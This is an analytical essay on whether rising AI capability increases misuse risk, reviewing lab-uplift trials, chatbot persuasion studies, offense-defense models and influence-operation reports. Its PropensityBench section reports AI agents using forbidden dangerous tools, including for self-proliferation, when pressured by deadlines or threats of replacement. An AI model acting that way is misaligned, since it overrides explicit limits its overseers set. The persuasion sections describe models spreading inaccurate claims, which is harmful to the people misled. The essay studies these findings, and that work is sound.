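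The trial was inconclusive because almost everybody failed. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore be wrong to report that AI "did not help".

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because a participant who stops at an early step also misses the later ones. After the trial, they ran a combined analysis to make up for the low success rates, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times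 as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models helped, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, so asking more questions alone does not seem to help.

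### Tacit knowledge

Hong and colleagues think the gap between written tests and laboratory work may come partly from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Examples include knowing how to keep a sample sterile or tell by sight that cells are unhealthy. Even if a model was trained on every published description of unhealthy cells, a novice looking down a microscope may not know which details to describe to it. A novice may also lose a week following advice that an expert could recognise as wrong.

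If tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier, better models will help experts much more than novices. Chan and colleagues consider it a substantial barrier today, but according to a later analysis they cite, people overstate the barrier, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Accurate guidance doesn't ensure that a novice can follow it, though, and Active Site's participants struggled both to get accurate guidance and to follow it.

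The trial's results partly support the sceptics of tacit knowledge. Growing cells seemed to be the task that depended most on sterile technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. These are errors in explicit knowledge, and newer models can correct such errors without acquiring any feel for laboratory work. At least some of the difficulty in the trial was therefore specific to the models of 2025.

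Visual judgement may improve more slowly. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and participants who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at growing cells. A model that miscounts coffee mugs, as in Kelly and colleagues' exam, may also misjudge a dish of cells. But a model can prompt the user for more photographs or refer them to a video.

Laboratory robots might remove the need for some manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments, although the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Someone working in secret would still have to obtain and maintain such equipment. Active Site's participants did not face that problem because the trial provided a working laboratory.

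Repeating the trial with current models would show much more than arguing further about the original. The strongest general-purpose model participants could use was probably GPT-5, which became available partway through and is now far behind the best models. Such delays are common in research with human participants. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model already 21 months old.

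### Persuasion by a single message

Persuasion trials are much easier to run than biology trials, because thousands of people can take part online and each needs only a few minutes. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In the study, 24 models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues, such as healthcare for veterans. Participants read a message by a model, a message by a person, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with a policy.

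The 2024 preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* reports results from 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points towards the side it argued for. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the model's number of parameters, so doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase would add about 2.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or from 70 billion to 700 billion.

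Hackenburg and colleagues call these "sharply diminishing returns". Each extra parameter does add less than the one before, but developers have tended to multiply the size of their models, and 2.9 points for every tenfold increase would be steady progress. Their explanation of why size helped is a better reason to expect a ceiling. Small models sometimes wrote incoherent messages, strayed from the issue or failed to argue for the right side. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer had a significant effect. The two largest commercial models already avoided the failures completely, so greater size could not help them in this way. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

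### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a written message, a chatbot can answer a reader's doubts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger project, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes.

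Talking with the models was clearly more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. Conversation changed opinions 41% more with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Model size mattered less for persuasion than how developers trained the model after pretraining. Across all models, ten times as much pretraining computation was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. The pattern was reliable among open models that the researchers had given identical later training. Among commercial models, whose developers had each used their own methods, the estimate was only 0.32 points and could easily have been zero. The table uses estimates of the commercial models' pretraining computation because their developers do not publish it.

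| Model | Pretraining computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | about 12 | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their later training, but the newer one was the most persuasive of the four models. In a direct comparison, it was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older version, a bigger gain than the researchers predict from making a frontier model 100 times larger.

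Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically for persuasion. They used records of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot produced at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open models, which averaged 7.3 points without it. With this method, a model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Training open models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

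Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, much less than people worried about targeted propaganda might expect.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies for persuasiveness also made the open models slightly less accurate.

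The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. A better explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. They estimate that a chatbot combining every successful method would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is almost seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

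### Newer models and campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated parts of this work with newer models and 19,145 participants, and also compared chatbots with real political advertising. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted 13.6% of participants and a video shifted an estimated 5.9%. The 5.9% estimate comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had left the minimum-wage video blank.

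Participants also gave the chatbots more attention than a 30- to 60-second video, and they had agreed to take part in a survey. The result shows that a conversation can persuade more than an advert when both reach the same person. But a campaign can show an advert to people who would never choose to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested four models with two instructions each. One simply told the model to persuade, and the other, which had worked so well in Britain, told it to use facts. The figures show how many more participants per hundred took the chatbot's side.

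| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The instruction to use facts gave no overall advantage, and it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive either, but conversations that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were more persuasive. Nobody assigned these tactics at random, and a chatbot may suggest a petition only when someone already seems convinced. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that AI generally persuades people by supplying facts.

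Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness, but their evidence is weak. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and humans, but comparing separate experiments is risky. In Chen and colleagues' own data, Grok 4 was usually the least persuasive model, even though they note that it had roughly doubled o3's score on a very difficult academic exam.

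### What general capability predicts

In biology, a model's general capability predicts its scores on written tests well across generations of models, and those scores largely determine how much the model helps novices with computer tasks. Nobody has shown a similarly close relationship for laboratory work, where the outcome also depends on the user's skill and on which step is hardest. Developers can also weaken the link between general capability and performance in biology by filtering virology out of the training data.

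The persuasion experiments mostly measured model size, which is not the same as general capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in AI increasingly come from training and techniques applied after pretraining. The newer GPT-4o may therefore have been more persuasive than larger models partly because it was better at many things, so its advantage does not show that general capability is unimportant. The experiment with the small open model gives clearer evidence, because choosing its replies for persuasiveness made it more persuasive without giving it any new knowledge of law or chemistry. A developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can therefore improve persuasiveness separately.

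Progress would probably also differ between the two fields. A laboratory project, like the attack on Zero Energy, fails if any essential step fails, so few novices might finish until AI removed the last obstacle, and then the number could rise quickly. Persuasion doesn't depend on completing every step, because each conversation can shift someone's opinion a little even if the next one fails. Its main limit may be people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, detailed conversations work best, and that it is unclear how many people would choose to have them outside an experiment.

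## From ability to harm

The fifth step of the claim is that people who intend harm could use a general system's abilities. Whether they can depends on their access, whether the model refuses, the work that AI can't do for them, and the people trying to stop them. More ability therefore adds a great deal of danger for some crimes and very little for others.

### A project with five stages

Suppose a harmful project must succeed at all five of its stages. If success at one stage does not affect the odds at another, the project's chance of success is the five chances multiplied together. The table uses invented numbers for two such projects. In each, two stages are mental, such as choosing a method and planning the work, and AI helps only with those. In the second project, one physical stage has only a 1% chance of success.

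| Project | No AI help | AI raises mental stages to 90% | AI makes mental stages certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five stages start at 50% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| One physical stage at 1%, the rest start at 50% | 0.06% | 0.20% | 0.25% |

AI help at 90% more than triples the chance of success in both projects, but the second still fails about 499 times in 500. Making the AI perfect at the mental stages adds little more. Raising the physical stage from 1% to 10% would make success ten times as likely, so the second project's chances depend most on whether AI can help with that stage. The laboratory trials with novices suggest that AI helped only modestly with it in 2025.

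The calculation assumes one try per stage. Someone who can try a stage with a 50% chance of success five times has a 97% chance of passing it. An intruder can often retry easily, whereas a person who alarms a chemical supplier may not get a second chance. The calculation also assumes a fixed plan, but a capable model might suggest a different plan that avoids the hardest stage.

Written fraud may have no difficult physical stage, and AI can multiply the number of attempts. A fraudster who sends a hundred times as many letters can expect about a hundred times as many victims, even if each letter is no more convincing. Greater AI ability should therefore lead to harm most directly in fraud and hacking, and least directly where people have to make and deliver something physical.

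### Willingness

A model with a dangerous ability may refuse to use it, or may use it when nobody asked. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied the second possibility by testing whether AI agents take a forbidden shortcut when their work goes badly.

Each of the 979 scenarios gives an agent a job and two tools that could finish it, one safe and one dangerous. The dangerous tool might, for example, seize extra privileges on a computer system to read some logs. The instructions name the dangerous tool, explain the damage it would do and forbid the agent to use it. Both tools are simulated, so an agent can choose the dangerous one without having the skill it represents.

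The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure of one of six kinds, such as a closer deadline or the threat of replacement. Its score is the percentage of scenarios in which it ever uses the forbidden tool. The scenarios cover hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself.

Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. The models could recognise the rule, since more than 99% of their answers confirmed that the instructions did not allow the tool. Many models' choices seemed to depend more on the tool's name than on its effects. When the researchers gave the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings in place, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

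Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation between general capability and safe behaviour was about 0.10. They describe its direction inconsistently, and a figure caption implies that more capable models were slightly less safe. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the result rules out only a very strong relationship.

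OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%, although both were among the strongest models of their time. All four OpenAI models used it in less than 50% of scenarios, and all three Google models in more than 65%. This suggests that a developer's training choices affect willingness more than general capability does.

A near-zero correlation between a model's ability and its tendency to take harmful shortcuts is not reassuring, because a stronger model can do more damage when it takes one. The experiment also leaves out ordinary misuse, because no user in it wants to cause harm. An agent that never takes a harmful shortcut under deadline pressure might still answer a poisoner's innocent-sounding question.

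Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 models available by July 2025, likewise gives no sign that models become safer as they improve. Safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion (several agents working together to commit fraud) were gradually lower in newer models. However, the hacking tests measure whether a model can break into systems, so a lower score may simply reflect greater ability. None of the models crossed the laboratory's early-warning line for hacking, but that finding was soon out of date, as OpenAI gave Astra its "Critical" rating 14 months later.

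### Access

A developer's training choices protect people only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to stop it refusing harmful requests. Closed models have safeguards too, but the security researcher Eric Rescorla (2026) thinks it is impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing these models.

Restricting access can therefore delay misuse, by about half a year for hacking if open-weight models continue to lag behind closed ones by as much as they do now. The value of the delay depends on whether defenders can use the time, as software companies do when they repair flaws with the help of the best closed models.

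*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two situations in which having the better model may not help. The first is a field where performance is near its ceiling, so the leaders are hardly better than everyone else. The second is a field where attackers have the advantage. For example, an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. The paper suggests that releasing models widely may be unacceptably risky in fields that favour attackers, such as biotechnology.

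### Attack and defence

If everyone gets better tools, attackers and defenders both improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains more. Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

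N is the total number of flaws. A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days |
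|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. Defenders benefit later, because they eventually find them all. AI that searches for flaws adds effort on both sides, so it could make software less safe for a time and then much safer.

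In the model, nobody adds new flaws and each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Some heavily audited programs, such as curl, may already be near the bottom of the table.

A small hospital is much worse off because it cannot match an attacker's effort. If the attacker's effort is 8 and the defender's is 1, the formula gives 7.2 zero-days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that organisations with weak defences already have more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. AI could therefore increase break-ins by saving attackers time, without finding any new flaws.

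Defenders can also limit the damage after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who divides money between finding flaws and responding to attacks, and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When attacks are cheapest, the best plan puts all the extra money into faster response. Compared with spending only on finding flaws, this cuts the expected duration of a compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units of time and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Because these results come from a formal model, they show which kind of spending can pay off but not how much a real company would save.

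In some conflicts, defenders may never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor works 80% of the time, 10 interceptors against 10 missiles let 2 through on average, and 100 against 100 let 20 through. The ship cannot fire unlimited interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens, and deception such as phishing, to later work, so their result for software is no reason to expect defenders to eventually win in biology.

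*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that even in hacking, the balance between attack and defence has no single measure, because the term can refer to how often people attack, how much damage they do or how much an attack costs. With better defences, for example, break-ins might become rarer but more destructive.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions and the way people deploy AI will limit its harms more than the models' abilities will.

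They point out that a request often does not reveal its purpose. A phishing attack may involve reading public profiles, choosing a target, writing a persuasive email and using a stolen password. A model that only writes the email lacks the context to judge its purpose. Models trained to refuse every request that might contribute to a crime become useless for ordinary work, but without such training, criminals can divide a crime into innocent-looking requests.

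Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack takes place. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures keep the later of the five stages difficult even if the mental stages become easy.

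They also point out that people have coped with a similar change before. Automated tools that anyone could download have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly, partly because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that this does not apply to misuse, since an attacker has no such reorganisation to wait for. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they admit that governments have been slow to strengthen them. They still prefer strengthening them to restricting models, because restrictions depend on a single barrier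 that may last only a few months.

Their argument is convincing for harms that are common and limited in size. Banks learn something from each fraud, and society can survive the frauds that succeed in the meantime. The argument is much less convincing for a catastrophe that a few people could cause. If 1,000 groups attempted the second project in the first table, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 46% without AI and about 87% with AI help at 90%. With only ten groups, the chances are 0.6% and 2%. These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows how many groups would try, but they show that an attack that nearly always fails can still be a serious danger if enough groups try it.

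*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to treat catastrophes differently. Industries such as aviation became safe gradually by learning from accidents. But some harms from AI, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, could be irreversible or global, leaving little opportunity to learn from the first one.

This reply does not show that restricting models would work better. A determined group can wait out a barrier that lasts six months, but screening DNA orders could still stop the group after that. However, screening has to work against every serious attempt, and governments have to introduce it before a disaster, when voters may not yet be willing to pay for it.

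### Recorded misuse

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. A Russian group had created a research organisation called the Social Research Center to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be the staff's own research rather than AI-generated text.

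The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. The most successful campaign OpenAI had caught therefore used AI largely for office work, though part of the evidence for its success comes from what the operatives told their bosses, whom they had reason to impress.

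The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also used AI to write large numbers of social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. AI probably saved the most effort on the comments, yet they achieved the least. This fits the earlier suggestion that people's attention limits persuasion more than a model's skill does.

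These cases resemble earlier ones. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting another supposed group of experts, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, reports that such groups typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other traditional tools. They may also use different companies' models for different parts of the work.

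The evidence on ordinary crime is broader but less precise. Bengio and colleagues find it well documented that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. They also find growing evidence of its use in real cyberattacks, much of it from AI companies' own investigations. But there is little systematic data on how common or serious AI-assisted crime is.

These records show that people misuse AI, but not that misuse grows as models become more capable. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and recorded cases would rise with the number of users, or if companies searched harder, even if the models never improved. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which model each criminal used, what it contributed and what the criminal would have done without it. The Russian operators, for instance, could presumably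 have written their reports without AI.

### Rare and severe events

Recorded cases are even weaker evidence about catastrophes. Suppose four years pass without an AI-assisted attack that kills many people. If the chance of such an attack is the same each year and the years are independent, an annual chance of 53% would still produce four years without one about one time in twenty. Four years without an attack are therefore strong evidence only against a very high annual risk. The chance is also unlikely to stay constant as models improve, so years with weaker models are weak evidence about the next year.

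Researchers cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe by extending the trend in small crimes. The Russian campaign needed staff, false identities and patience, while a biological attack would need materials and laboratory skill. Success at one is weak evidence of ability to do the other, and most people who want to influence an election do not want to start an epidemic.

Failed attempts could be much more useful evidence. If investigators recorded the stage at which each plot failed, researchers could replace some of the invented numbers in the five-stage model with real estimates. If several plotters had good instructions from an AI but could not obtain the materials, that would be evidence that controls on materials were working. If later plotters obtained the materials and failed only in the laboratory, researchers would have a warning, before anyone had succeeded, that one of the barriers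 had weakened.
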